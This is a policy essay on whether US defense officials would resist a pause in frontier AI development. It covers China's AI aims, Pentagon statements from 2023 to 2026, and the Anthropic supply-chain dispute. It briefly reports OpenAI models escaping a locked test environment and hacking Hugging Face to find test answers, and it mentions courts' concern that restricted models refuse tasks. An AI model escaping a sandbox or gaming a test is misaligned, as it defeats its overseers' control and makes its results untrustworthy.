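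The *Obsolete* critique cites China's 2017 national AI plan, which aims to make the country the world's main center of AI innovation by 2030. The plan's target of a one-trillion-yuan AI industry looks like ordinary industrial ambition rather than the explosive growth that some forecasters expect from AGI. But the State Council published the plan five years before ChatGPT, and many people have changed their minds about AGI since, so more recent evidence is more useful.

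### What China's government appears to want

Kyle Chan, a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, told a House committee in April 2026 that the goal of Chinese policymakers "is not to achieve AGI" but to put AI to use (Chan, 2026). The hearing was about Chinese theft of American AI, so the committee was unlikely to welcome this view. *Inside China's mind on AI* (VandeHei, 2026) similarly describes officials who focus on spreading AI through every level of the domestic economy in forms they can monitor and steer.

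By then, the commission's own staff had published a paper, *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), that makes the 2024 claim harder to defend. *Two Loops* explains that the Chinese term 通用人工智能, often translated as "artificial general intelligence", refers in Chinese documents to AI with broad abilities. The term doesn't equate those abilities with human intelligence, although such systems might match people in some or all areas. Luong translates it as "general AI" and associates it with aims such as higher manufacturing productivity. An American reading a standard translation of a Chinese policy document could easily mistake a government request for more versatile software for the announcement of a race to AGI.

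For example, in April 2023 the Politburo, the Communist Party's senior leadership, called for attention to the development and risks of 通用人工智能. On Luong's reading, this is weak evidence of a race. Later policy fits that reading. In August 2025 the State Council started an "AI+ Initiative", with targets for using AI in science, industry, public services and government. Luong calls widespread adoption the policy's central organizing principle.

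China also appears to spend far less on AI than the United States. Luong cites estimates that four American companies invested at least $350 billion of capital in AI in 2025, while China's major cloud providers invested less than $40 billion. Another estimate put the Chinese figure at $98 billion. Even that is less than a third of the American figure, and a government that thought the first country to reach AGI would dominate the world would probably spend more.

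However, China might be spending less because it can't buy enough advanced chips. Luong leaves open whether China prefers its approach or adopted it out of necessity, and Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* attributes the direction of Chinese developers to both industry constraints and government policy. This uncertainty is important for anyone planning a pause, because China's restraint might last through an American halt if it is a preference, but could end as soon as China's factories improved if the cause is a chip shortage.

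China's response to available American chips is a partial test of whether it is racing to AGI. A government in a hurry would presumably take every good chip it could get. According to Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, a December 2026 note on US technology controls, Beijing is instead trying to do without American chips to make its own industry self-reliant. It is doing this even though American computing capacity is several times larger than China's. This suggests that Beijing values independence more than speed, at least for now. It could also be preparing for a longer race, since a country that depended on its rival's chips could lose them when it most needed them.

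### The best evidence on the other side

Statements by Chinese companies are much stronger evidence of a race than Chinese policy is. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, said in 2024 that AGI was the company's goal. In 2025, Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, described AGI as a step toward superintelligence. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) recounts that by November 2026 the leaders of Chinese AI labs were talking openly about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build better AI systems. Zhipu wanted its next model to be "fully self-training", and Tencent's chief AI scientist called the concept "a very plain idea".

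These companies also have state support. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) reported in November that China was distributing open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, to increase other countries' dependence, and that state policy and capital backed the effort. One annex to the report covers state support for AI developers, and another covers Zhipu and the Chinese military's cyber force. China's government has also supported research aimed more directly at general intelligence, including work at the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, founded in 2020.

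A government can help a company build AGI without believing in AGI itself. If Chinese officials fund Zhipu to get better factory software, and Zhipu uses the money to automate AI research, China could approach AGI without its leaders having decided to race for it. Those leaders could also change their minds quickly once a company showed them something impressive.

The House committee concluded that much of China's apparent progress rests on capabilities its developers extracted from American models. If so, Chinese companies would slow down when American companies stopped releasing better models to copy, as in Gan's model of a follower that depends on the leader's knowledge. An American pause would then shrink the lead less than a simple comparison of the two countries' models suggests. But Chinese companies clearly care about reaching the frontier, since they go to such trouble to stay close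 to it.

Party leaders may be thinking more about AGI than they did in 2024. In mid-November 2026, an article in *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theoretical journal, warned that in an "intelligence explosion" AI could develop goals that conflict with human expectations and threaten human survival. jacquesthibs reports that Matt Sheehan, who researches Chinese AI policy, considers this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet. The article didn't call for slowing down, and some readers may take it as the journal's own view. A few days later, after meeting Xi Jinping in Shenzhen, President Trump said they had agreed to "do some joint guardrails" for AI. China's short account of the meeting adds little detail.

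The *Qiushi* article can support either side of the argument. Leaders have more reason to want to be the first to control an intelligence explosion if they expect one, but more reason to accept a joint halt if they fear for human survival.

Helberg's statement went well beyond the public evidence in November 2024, and the evidence published since then mostly counts against it as a description of the government's aims. The more modest claim that Chinese companies with state support are trying to build AGI is well supported. The distinction matters because the US lead depends on how close the nearest Chinese developer is, whatever the Politburo wants, while the danger of provoking a race depends mainly on the Chinese government.

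### What happened to the idea

Congress did not create the program. In a January 2025 memo to the incoming president, the Special Competitive Studies Project, a policy group close to the security establishment and founded by former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, urged the government to prepare for AGI as a matter of national security. This was a broader and more cautious aim than a crash program to build AGI.

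Two months later, Schmidt, Hendrycks and Wang argued against an AGI Manhattan Project in *Superintelligence Strategy* because they thought China might respond with sabotage. This was a strategic objection that didn't depend on Tegmark's view of the risks. Schmidt and Wang also had strong ties to defense. Schmidt had chaired an official commission on AI and national security, and Wang ran a company that did business with the Pentagon.

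In its 2025 report, the commission proposed a similar race in quantum computing. It called for "Quantum First" by 2030, a national goal for quantum computers that could outperform ordinary ones in cryptography, drug discovery and materials science. Breaking Defense's *Congress should establish, fund new quantum tech initiative to beat China* (2025) described the proposal as a sweeping initiative to stay ahead of China. The commissioners still mentioned AI as a field in which the leader would gain a lasting advantage in intelligence and targeting.

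The commission was more open about its assumptions this time. The USCC's *Recommendations* says that, for the quantum proposal, the commission "presumes" that China is actively racing to build machines able to break codes and is probably concealing its most advanced work. Stating the presumption lets readers question it, but it is very hard to disprove because a lack of visible activity can count as evidence of concealment. A security agency that reasoned about AGI this way might never accept that a rival had paused, however little its satellites and spies found.

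The 2025 list also contains a classified recommendation on technology competition with China. It could concern AGI, so the shift to quantum technology doesn't prove that the commission lost interest. Kuiken, who had defended the AGI program to Axios, was the commission's vice chair by 2026.

Two of the 2025 proposals on AI chips could be useful in a pause. The USCC wanted the Commerce Department to require tracking technology in export-controlled advanced chips, and to let Chinese customers rent chips above a certain power through the cloud instead of buying them. Cloud companies would have to identify these customers and report suspicious activity. The commission wanted to prevent smuggling and military use, but renting would also let a government cut off access during a crisis, since it can't recall chips after they are sold. Tracking would help inspectors locate large numbers of chips.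 The Commerce Department has since become stricter about renting. Rhodium Group notes that in November 2026 the department closed a loophole that let Chinese developers rent American computing power in overseas data centers.

The USCC's *2026 Annual Report to Congress* (2026), released on November 18, has a chapter on China's attempt to control every layer of AI technology "from wafer to weights". The summary of its 30 recommendations in Radio Free Asia's *美国会对华年度报告出炉* (2026) doesn't include an AGI program. The commission was now more concerned about Chinese open-weight AI models running inside the United States. It wanted independent security assessments and time-limited authorizations before anyone used them in critical infrastructure, for national security or with sensitive personal data. Exporters of advanced AI chips to China would have to show that their sales didn't take manufacturing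 capacity needed for American AI.

In 2024 the commission proposed no safety checks on an American AGI. Two years later it proposed outside checks on Chinese models that were less capable than the best American ones. Its concern was still China, not AI that escapes human control. The assessors Congress would need for these checks could also examine American models, but someone other than the commission would have to propose that.

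### Whether the Genesis Mission is a version of the idea

The closest thing to an official AI Manhattan Project is the Genesis Mission, which President Trump launched by executive order in November 2025. The order describes an effort "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project". It directs the Energy Department, several of whose laboratories grew out of the original project, to build a shared platform of supercomputers, scientific data, AI models and automated laboratories. Researchers are to use it on problems in fields such as nuclear energy, biotechnology and new materials. In December 2025 the department announced agreements with 24 organizations, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

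| | Commission's 2024 proposal | Genesis Mission at its launch |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Race to AGI and acquire it | Use AI to speed up scientific research |
| Who directs it | Left open | Energy Department |
| Who develops frontier models | Companies, under government contracts | Companies, mainly with private money |
| DX priority rating | Yes | Not part of the order |
| Provision for a pause | None | None |

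Like the commission's proposal, the Genesis Mission invokes the Manhattan Project and its urgency, but it has a different goal. The national laboratories may train specialized scientific models, but the order doesn't direct them to build AGI or give the government control over what companies train, so the mission isn't a government-led AGI project.

The mission would probably be easier to combine with a pause than the commission's program would. A laboratory that uses a finished model to search for new materials can keep using it while the companies stop training the next one, so a halt of several months would delay some improvements without shutting the mission down. A halt in frontier training would stop the main work of the commission's program.

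The Genesis Mission could still develop into something closer to the commission's plan. It builds on secure sites, large computers, staff with clearances and working relationships with the AI companies, all of which a government would need if it later wanted to direct frontier development. The same laboratories could also test advanced models or develop ways to verify a pause if their instructions were changed, without the need for a new institution.

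## How defense officials answered calls to slow AI, 2023 to 2026

The commissioners who proposed a race to AGI in 2024 did not address the possibility of a pause. Defense officials have had to address it because of two public calls for a slowdown. The first, in spring 2023, came mostly from researchers and technologists outside the leading AI companies, and the second, in 2026, came from the companies themselves. Officials refused both times and gave much the same reason.

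### The six-month pause of 2023

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking all AI developers to pause training of systems more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4 for at least six months. The signers, who included Elon Musk and the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, wanted developers and outside experts to use the pause to agree on safety protocols that independent experts could audit.

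Two senior Pentagon officials rejected calls for a six-month pause on AI at a technology conference in Baltimore on May 3, 2023. "If we stop, guess who's not going to stop: potential adversaries overseas," said John Sherman, the chief information officer, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon CIO and CDAO*. Craig Martell, the department's first chief digital and AI officer, told the same conference that the United States would lose its leadership if it stopped for six months. Three weeks later, Sherman answered "No" to people who favored "taking a knee for six months," according to *Pentagon won't pause pursuit of AI, CIO Sherman says* (Demarest, 2023).

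Martell's claim implies that the US lead was about six months at most. He asked the audience to think back half a year, when OpenAI hadn't yet released ChatGPT, and it's easy to see why six months seemed long. But the letter only called for a pause in training more powerful models, so companies could have kept selling the ones they had. Sam Altman had also said in April that OpenAI wasn't yet training GPT-5. The pause would probably have set the company back much less than six months.

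Sherman also suggested that a global halt would be virtually impossible to carry out, according to Nextgov's *Pentagon CIO warns against pause in AI development*. This practical objection would be somewhat weaker if governments had better ways of checking on each other. In their reported remarks, neither Sherman nor Martell argued that a halt would be bad if every country kept to it.

The Pentagon had little to lose from a pause in 2023. Martell said clean data and a good dashboard would satisfy the vast majority of the demand for AI he heard about. He and Sherman seem to have worried about the country's general position, or what the military might need later.

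Martell told the conference he was "scared to death" of generative AI. He feared that people would trust language models too much when the suppliers hadn't built in the right safeguards and the department had no way to validate them, not that machines would rebel like Skynet in the *Terminator* films. For the longer term, he wanted ethicists and technologists to help work out how and when to use AI. The signers of the open letter wanted a six-month pause for similar work, which Martell apparently thought the United States could do without stopping.

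In March 2024, shortly before he left the government, Martell also complained to a House subcommittee that companies were selling AI as a single thing that decides who wins (The Washington Times, 2024). He called the idea that "if we have it, we win and if they have it, we lose" "fundamentally flawed", and wanted officials to judge AI one use at a time. His testimony weakens the case he had made against a pause ten months earlier. If AI is a collection of tools, the military might lose its advantage in some of them during a six-month delay, which is a much smaller loss than defeat.

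### The January 2026 strategy

Martell's successor, Radha Plumb, didn't share his doubts about the race, at least in public. In April 2025, after leaving the post, she warned that the United States might lose its technological superiority to China unless it developed and deployed AI faster, according to Defense One's *'All hands on deck' moment in the US-China AI race* (2025).

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth turned a similar view into orders on January 9, 2026, in a six-page strategy memo from the Department of War (2026). Hegseth wrote that military AI "is going to be a race for the foreseeable future" and that "speed wins". His instructions included these:

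- The department's AI office must arrange with suppliers to have the latest models in service within 30 days of their public release, and this becomes a primary criterion for buying models.
- A "Barrier Removal Board" meets monthly and can waive any requirement that isn't in statute. Hegseth's examples of possible "blockers" include testing and certification.
- The AI office must measure how quickly its main projects put AI into use, and report the results every month.

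Hegseth uses the phrase "AI arms race" once in the memo's public text, in a paragraph about software architecture, to argue for systems with parts that the department can replace quickly. The public text doesn't mention China or any other rival, though the memo's classified annex might.

In the sentence of his memo that bears most directly on a pause, Hegseth asks officials to accept that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment." AI researchers would naturally take "imperfect alignment" to mean AI systems that don't do what people intend. But officials also use "alignment" to mean agreement between offices or policies, and the memo's other two uses of the word have that meaning. Hegseth doesn't define the term, and the surrounding paragraph is about how quickly the department adopts new tools. He may have been telling commanders to put up with unreliable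 AI, or only to stop waiting for every office to agree. He clearly preferred speed in either case, but the sentence is weaker evidence about the control of advanced AI than it first appears.

The memo is entirely about using models that companies have already finished. A halt in frontier training wouldn't break the 30-day rule, because the newest public model would remain the newest for longer. Hegseth also prefers competition between small teams to central planning and wants to draw on the hundreds of billions of dollars that private companies are investing, an approach far from a government-led project.

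The buying rule could still discourage a company from pausing alone. Hegseth wrote that the department can't work with models that are "months or years old", and a company that paused for six months would have only months-old models to offer while its competitors had newer ones. A halt that covered every American company wouldn't put any of them at a disadvantage with the Pentagon.

Meanwhile, the department lost many of the people who could check what it was buying. According to War on the Rocks, Hegseth cut the operational testing office's staff by about half in May 2025, and the office then dropped nearly 100 programs from its oversight list. *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026) reports, citing a Government Accountability Office review, that the office in charge of responsible AI had filled only three of its ten authorized posts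 by February 2026. Martell had wanted the department to be able to validate models itself. With so few testers, it is less able to do so, and less likely to discover a problem serious enough to make its leaders want a pause.

### What the companies asked for

By the summer of 2026, AI companies had their own evidence that AI systems could go wrong. In July, OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had broken out of a locked test environment, reached the internet and hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The models were searching for the answers to a cybersecurity test OpenAI was giving them.

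A week after the disclosure, employees of the leading companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". It had 1,224 signers, according to thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reports that they included Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, and the head of AI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind. Axios reported that OpenAI helped shape the wording and that Altman had discussed the need for pacing with White House officials.

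The signers' one request was for Washington to back international work on the technical and institutional tools that would be "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", meaning AI that builds its own successors. They didn't ask any company to stop, pause or slow down at that point. Peter Wildeford, head of policy at the AI Policy Network, told Nolan that many of the signers he had talked to didn't want a pause but did want the option of slowing down later, with a third party to support it.

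A defense official could accept all of this without slowing down, and could use the results to answer Sherman's 2023 objection. If a global halt seems impossible because nobody could verify it, tools for verifying it are worth developing even if nobody expects to use them soon. The tools might also make a one-sided halt safer, because a government that could see a rival's training runs would know when to restart its own.

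One signer, the OpenAI researcher Alex Zhao, compared the AI race to the Manhattan Project and warned that fear of falling behind could lead governments to tolerate catastrophic risks.

### September 2026

In September, several company leaders went further than the July statement. Amodei called for slower development, and Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind later supported him, according to Népszava's *A Pentagon szerint nemzetbiztonsági érdek, hogy az USA megnyerje az AI-versenyt* (2026), which draws partly on reporting by Politico. Musk, unlike Altman, had signed the 2023 letter. Népszava also reported that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, rejected the idea, although Meta's chief scientist had signed the July statement.

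Calls to slow AI did not persuade the Pentagon's leaders. Troy Meink, the secretary of the Air Force, said that winning the AI race and staying ahead was probably among the most important things the United States had to do, for military and economic reasons, and that the country couldn't lose the race. Senator Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, replied that an AI system that escapes control and breaks into computers endangers the Pentagon as much as anyone else. He thought the Pentagon could be very good at assessing such risks but had so far avoided doing so.

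Cameron Stanley, who held Martell's old post, gave the best-known answer when asked about calls for a slowdown: "unilateral disarmament is the wrong approach" (Graham, 2026, *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*).

According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), a senior official who had recently left the government had already used the same "disarmament" language in August about a different decision. That decision was whether the National Security Agency should shut off Anthropic's Mythos model, which it was using to find weaknesses in the Pentagon's systems and testing against foreign networks. "Disarmament" fits that case quite well, since the agency would have lost a capability it already had. It fits a slowdown in training less well, because the Pentagon would keep every model it was using and would get the next one later than it might have.

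"Unilateral" fairly described part of what the companies proposed. If only American companies slow down, the United States is slowing alone, even if those companies coordinate with each other. But the July signers had asked for an international effort, and Stanley's phrase does not address that request.

| | Spring 2023 | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who wanted a slowdown | Mostly researchers and technologists outside the leading companies | Heads of several leading companies |
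| What they wanted | Six months without training models more powerful than GPT-4 | Slower frontier development |
| Pentagon's use of generative AI | Very little | More than 2 million users in one week |
| Officials' main objection | Adversaries would not stop | Adversaries would gain ground |

The Pentagon became much more dependent on AI between the two requests. GenAI.mil, the platform that gives its staff access to commercial models, had about half a million "power users" by September (Harper, 2026, *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million ‘power users’*). This dependence gave officials more reason to object to losing existing models, but little more reason to object to waiting for new ones.

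The change in who was asking made surprisingly little difference. In 2023 officials could assume that the people who wanted a pause didn't understand the technology or had no stake in it, but in 2026 those people included some who were building it and had a great deal of money to lose. If officials had refused mainly because they doubted the danger, they might have shown some sign of reconsidering. Instead they kept to the argument about rivals, which doesn't depend on how dangerous AI is. However, the Pentagon was in a bitter dispute with Anthropic by then, so its officials may have been inclined to distrust anything Amodei proposed.

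### The president's changing tone

President Trump at first sided with the Pentagon and went further. On September 14 he called fears of AI destroying humanity a "hoax", the Associated Press reported. According to Népszava, he thought the fears were unfounded because advanced AI would remain under human control.

Trump's tone changed within a week. In a social media post, he floated an "AI Force" that would "cherish" AI and help it grow but would also be "looking for BAD" (Graham, 2026, *Trump floats 'AI Force' to boost industry*). At the end of the month, the White House announced an accord with AI companies, and the vice president stressed that the administration would rather work with them than regulate them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord*).

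In early November, Reuters quoted Trump as saying "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they didn't leave the United States far behind China. Bloomberg reported that on November 19 he told foreign leaders that AI's bad elements needed careful management but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation".

In about two months, the president moved from denying the danger to accepting that someone should manage it, but he didn't commit to slowing anything down. His condition about China concerns the gap between the two countries, not the speed of either, so a pause that China also observed would easily meet it. Taken literally, the condition would even let the United States slow down until China caught up, since being level isn't being far behind. But that is probably too much to infer from an offhand remark, especially by a president whose view had changed so recently.

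### How much the refusals show

An official in Stanley's position would probably reject a slowdown whatever the department privately thought. His official biography at the CDAO, the Pentagon's AI office, says his job is to speed up the Pentagon's adoption of AI. In May 2026 he told Congress that recent combat had settled whether military AI works and that the remaining question was how to extend it to more than three million users (Stanley, 2026). Endorsing a slowdown four months later would have been strange.

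His answer is only weak evidence that the department would fight a mutual pause. Suppose, for illustration, that an AI chief would publicly reject calls for a slowdown 95% of the time if the department would fight a mutual pause, and 80% of the time if it would accept one. Someone who began by thinking there was a 50% chance that the department would fight should raise that to only about 54% after hearing the rejection.

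Officials also have a budgetary reason to refuse, since an AI office that asks Congress for money because rivals are catching up can't easily welcome a delay. Plumb no longer had a budget to defend when she called for more speed in 2025, so her statement is somewhat better evidence that Pentagon AI chiefs really believe the argument about China.

Officials may also be bargaining. A government that hoped for a mutual pause would have good reason to rule out a one-sided one, because China would have less reason to offer anything in return if it expected the United States to stop anyway. Officials who want to race and officials who want a deal would therefore both probably refuse to stop alone. Their approach to verification would distinguish them, because those who wanted a deal would pay for research on monitoring data centers and ask the intelligence agencies how quickly they could detect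 a large Chinese training run.

Such work might be hard to see from outside. The Pentagon has renamed its AI office the Super Intelligence Office and redesigned its website, and experts have urged the office to give the public the kind of information its predecessor did (Vincent, 2026, *Questions about DOD’s frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand*).

The January memo is stronger evidence than the speeches, because it changes what the department buys and what its staff must report. But it shows that the department wants to use AI quickly, which is compatible with accepting a pause in building more advanced AI. Officials' objections also don't determine what a president will do. Eisenhower suspended nuclear tests in 1958 even though the Pentagon and the Atomic Energy Commission opposed it. Officials who dislike a pause could still do a lot to shorten it, since they would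 supply much of the advice on whether China was catching up.

### Security figures who wanted more caution

A few prominent people from the security establishment have supported slowing AI development, or at least questioned the value of speeding it up. Mike Mullen, a retired admiral who chaired the Joint Chiefs of Staff from 2007 to 2011, and Susan Rice, President Obama's former national security adviser, signed the Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* in October 2025. The statement calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that developers can do it safely and controllably. This is far more than the 2023 letter asked for. The prohibition has no end date, so it would almost certainly need other countries to join.

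Richard Danzig, a former secretary of the Navy, made a more limited argument in *Technology Roulette* (2018). He accepted the military's reasons for seeking technological superiority but argued that superiority isn't the same as security, because an accident with AI or an engineered pathogen can harm the leading country as well as its rivals. He wanted the United States to plan for such accidents with both its allies and its adversaries.

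Mullen, Rice and Danzig had all left office, so they could speak more freely but no longer had to answer for falling behind. Serving officers can't easily contradict the defense secretary in public, so their silence doesn't show that they agree with him. The Associated Press article *As the Pentagon pushes for battlefield AI, some military leaders urge caution* (2026) reported in May, about four months after Hegseth's memo, that some had expressed reservations about how the military uses AI.

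Officers can be cautious about AI in battle without supporting a pause in frontier development. They might want more testing before a model helps choose targets and still want American companies to build the next model as fast as they can. But commanders have a professional reason to dislike weapons that behave unpredictably, whatever they think about superintelligence. If newer models turned out to be harder to control than older ones, that could give the military its own reason to wait for better ones.

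## Defense contracts with AI companies and the dispute with Anthropic

AI companies that want to know how the Pentagon would treat a pause can look beyond its officials' speeches to its contracts and, since February 2026, to what happened to Anthropic when it refused the department's terms.

### How the companies came to work for the military

Several leading companies used to restrict military work more than they do now. Google promised in 2018 not to build AI for weapons, after its employees protested its part in Project Maven, a Pentagon program that uses AI to analyze images. OpenAI banned "military and warfare" uses of its models until January 2024, when it removed those words but kept a ban on developing weapons. In June 2024 Anthropic started making exceptions to its usage policy so that selected agencies could use its Claude models to analyze foreign intelligence. Google dropped its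 promise in February 2025.

The Pentagon's AI office signed a contract with OpenAI in June 2025 and others with Anthropic, Google and Elon Musk's xAI in July. The Pentagon could spend up to $200 million on each contract, but at signing it committed only about $2 million to OpenAI. Anthropic's agreement ran for two years, according to *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), a ruling by the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California in one of the company's later lawsuits.

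The companies were to build prototypes, many of them AI agents for military and office work. That August, two former Pentagon officials complained in *Is the Pentagon Slowing Artificial Intelligence Adoption?* (Plumb and Horowitz, 2025) that the department was still only experimenting under the new contracts. They thought the real race with China was over adoption.

Adoption sped up after the Pentagon opened GenAI.mil with Google's Gemini in December 2025. ChatAI's *The Pentagon Turns to AI to Draft Congressional Reports* cites Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, as saying that 80,000 people used the platform in December and 1.5 million in June 2026, out of a workforce of about 3.5 million. Michael said AI could draft a report to Congress in five hours, compared with 200 hours of staff time without it, according to Fortune (2026).

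Much of this use was fairly basic. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) cites an official who said GenAI.mil couldn't build agents or work inside an email inbox. With a private Claude subscription at home, the official could do in 20 minutes what took four hours on government systems.

The military used AI more intensively on its classified networks. According to Kane and Chaudhry's *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (2026), Central Command used Claude, through Palantir's Maven software, to generate and prioritize about 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the 2026 campaign against Iran. On May 1 the Pentagon raised the number of frontier AI vendors it allowed on its most highly classified networks from one to eight.

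### What the contracts are worth to the companies

OpenAI's revenue was a reported $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. If the Pentagon had spent the full $200 million allowed under OpenAI's contract in one year, it would have paid $50 million a quarter, or 0.5% of that revenue. In 2025, when OpenAI's revenue was about a third as large, the share would have been higher but still under 2%. The ceilings of all four contracts add up to $800 million, roughly what OpenAI now takes in each week.

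So little money couldn't have sped up frontier development much, even if the companies had spent all of it on training. They probably spent most of it on fitting existing models to military systems. *U.S. military wants AI dominance. Feuds and China may thwart it* (2026) reports that defense and intelligence agencies have spent billions on AI more broadly. But that money went to projects such as weapons that need less human control and tests of vulnerable networks, rather than to developing new frontier models.

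The sums could become important if military use keeps growing. A $20 monthly subscription for each of the department's 3.5 million people would cost $840 million a year, about 2% of OpenAI's revenue at its recent rate. At $200 a month, a typical price for heavy users, the total would be $8.4 billion, or about a fifth of that revenue. A company that received most of that money would probably be reluctant to refuse the Pentagon's requests. However, the department would probably divide the money among several suppliers, and few of its staff can yet use AI that heavily.

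### Land, power and clearances

Help with electricity and building sites could be worth more than the contracts, because new data centers can wait years for a grid connection. In July 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to speed up permits for large data centers and told the Defense Department to look for sites on military bases that it could lease out. The Air Force offered land at five bases that October.

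If a military base let a company open a large data center six months early, the company could train its next model sooner, and the US lead over China would probably grow a little. The lease would also give the Pentagon some influence over the site. Officials could threaten not to renew it if they opposed a pause, or include a right to stop training if they wanted one. So far this is mostly a possibility. Companies can also get faster permits without selling anything to the military.

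Security clearances take longer. The Pentagon's counterintelligence agency spent 18 months vetting Anthropic before it gave the company a Top Secret facility clearance. Company staff with individual clearances can hear classified warnings about attempted theft, which may help protect a lead. They might also learn how far behind China is, which could reassure a company that was afraid to pause or alarm one that thought it had plenty of time.

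Working for the military did not reliably give Anthropic political protection. The company had a clearance, a contract and satisfied government users when the administration turned against it.

### The dispute over Claude

Anthropic allowed the Pentagon some uses of Claude that it denied its commercial customers, and permitted offensive cyber operations. But its terms always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Anthropic couldn't see what the Pentagon did with Claude and had no technical way to enforce these limits.

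In the fall of 2025, the Pentagon and Anthropic discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil. The Pentagon demanded that Claude be available for "all lawful uses", a condition that Hegseth's January 2026 memo extended to all of the department's AI contracts. Anthropic gave up most of its other restrictions but kept the two on autonomous killing and surveillance. Amodei argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough for autonomous killing and that existing law didn't account for the surveillance AI would make possible. Hegseth and Trump replied that the commander in chief, not a company, should decide how the military fights.

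At a meeting on February 24, Hegseth called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" but said other vendors "would never hold any veto power" over the department. He gave the company three days to agree. If it refused, he would either designate it a supply chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without the restrictions. Judge Rita Lin later pointed out that these threats were hard to reconcile, because using the act would have meant treating Anthropic as essential to national security, while the designation treated it as a danger.

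Anthropic refused. On February 27 Trump told every federal agency to stop using its products, and gave the Pentagon and some others six months to phase them out. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation and said that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. The government didn't use the Defense Production Act. Negotiations continued, and on March 4, the day Anthropic received the formal letter, Michael emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close".

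The designation hurt Anthropic far more than losing its contract would have. The contract was worth at most $200 million, while the company says it has lost billions of dollars of business, according to Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). Capital Brief reported that ten defense startups backed by one investment firm had stopped relying on Claude for defense work, and that Lockheed Martin was expected to remove Anthropic's technology too. Anthropic also gained some customers, as consumer downloads of its app surged, according to Michigan Public's *Pentagon labels AI company Anthropic a supply chain risk* (2026).

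A company considering a pause that the Pentagon might dislike would worry much more about this kind of loss than about losing a $200 million contract. That fear could make the company willing to give up less of its lead, even if no official ever mentioned a pause.

### What the courts decided

Hegseth had designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws, so the company sued in two courts. In San Francisco, Lin ruled on August 27 that the administration had unlawfully punished Anthropic for criticizing it. She also found no evidence that Anthropic could alter or shut down a model after delivering it, which was the main risk the Pentagon had cited. She agreed that the department could choose a different supplier. A week later, Michael insisted that Anthropic was still a designated risk because the designation under the second law remained in force, the Washington Examiner reported in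 *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a ‘supply chain risk’ despite court ruling* (2026).

In April, the federal appeals court in Washington refused to suspend that designation while it considered the challenge. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the court weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against interfering with military procurement during a war. On September 25 it ruled for the Pentagon, two to one. The majority noted that restrictions built into Claude had more than once stopped it from doing tasks that government users asked for (Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*). Judge Gregory Katsas, who wrote the opinion, also mentioned the "deeply sobering prospect" that overly constrained models might shut down during a military operation.

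This conflicts with Lin's finding less than it seems to, because a model's training can make it refuse a task at a bad moment even though Anthropic can't switch off a model that is already on a military network. The courts did disagree about the Pentagon's motive. Lin thought it was retaliation, while the appeals court thought the Pentagon acted because Anthropic had rejected a contract term the Pentagon considered essential, not because the company supports AI regulation.

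On October 13 Anthropic asked all the judges of the appeals court to rehear the case, and the request was still pending in November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the judges to agree, because the court has reversed rulings that favored the executive branch in three major cases since 2018.

### How hard it was to replace Claude

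When Trump announced the ban, the military had no ready substitute for Claude on its classified systems. Gemini and ChatGPT were available on unclassified ones, according to ExecutiveGov's *Pentagon to Phase Out Anthropic’s Claude After Trump Blacklists AI Firm*. In mid-March the Pentagon's AI chief, Stanley, said it would take more than a month just to start replacing the Anthropic products in use in Iran, as Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026) reported.

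The effort to remove Claude from contractors' systems was confused. On July 9 the Air Force Research Laboratory told its contractors to find every use of Anthropic's products by August 1 and remove them by September 1, almost a month before the department's deadline, according to Breaking Defense (2026). Within a month, contractors who had received the instructions learned they could disregard them for now.

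The NSA kept using Mythos, and its senior officials argued that the Pentagon's systems would be much harder to protect without the model. The NSA is part of the same department that had declared Anthropic a risk, so the security establishment disagreed internally about how much it needed the company.

Michael told reporters that by September 10 the Pentagon had moved about 90% of its classified AI work to other suppliers and would finish by the end of the month. The Maven work had moved months earlier. In October, Palantir's chief technology officer, Shyam Sankar, said the change had had no operational impact (Stan, 2026, *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI*). Both men had reasons to say the change went smoothly, since Michael had led the negotiations with Anthropic and Palantir sells Maven. If they are roughly right, the department replaced its main classified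 AI supplier in about seven months.

That suggests the military doesn't depend on any one company for long unless that company's model can do something its rivals' models can't. The Pentagon could replace Claude in Maven because other models were good enough, but NSA officials evidently didn't think other models were good enough to replace Mythos. A company that paused alone would therefore keep some bargaining power while its current model was the best, but would lose it as others caught up.

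### Whether the Pentagon would also resist a pause

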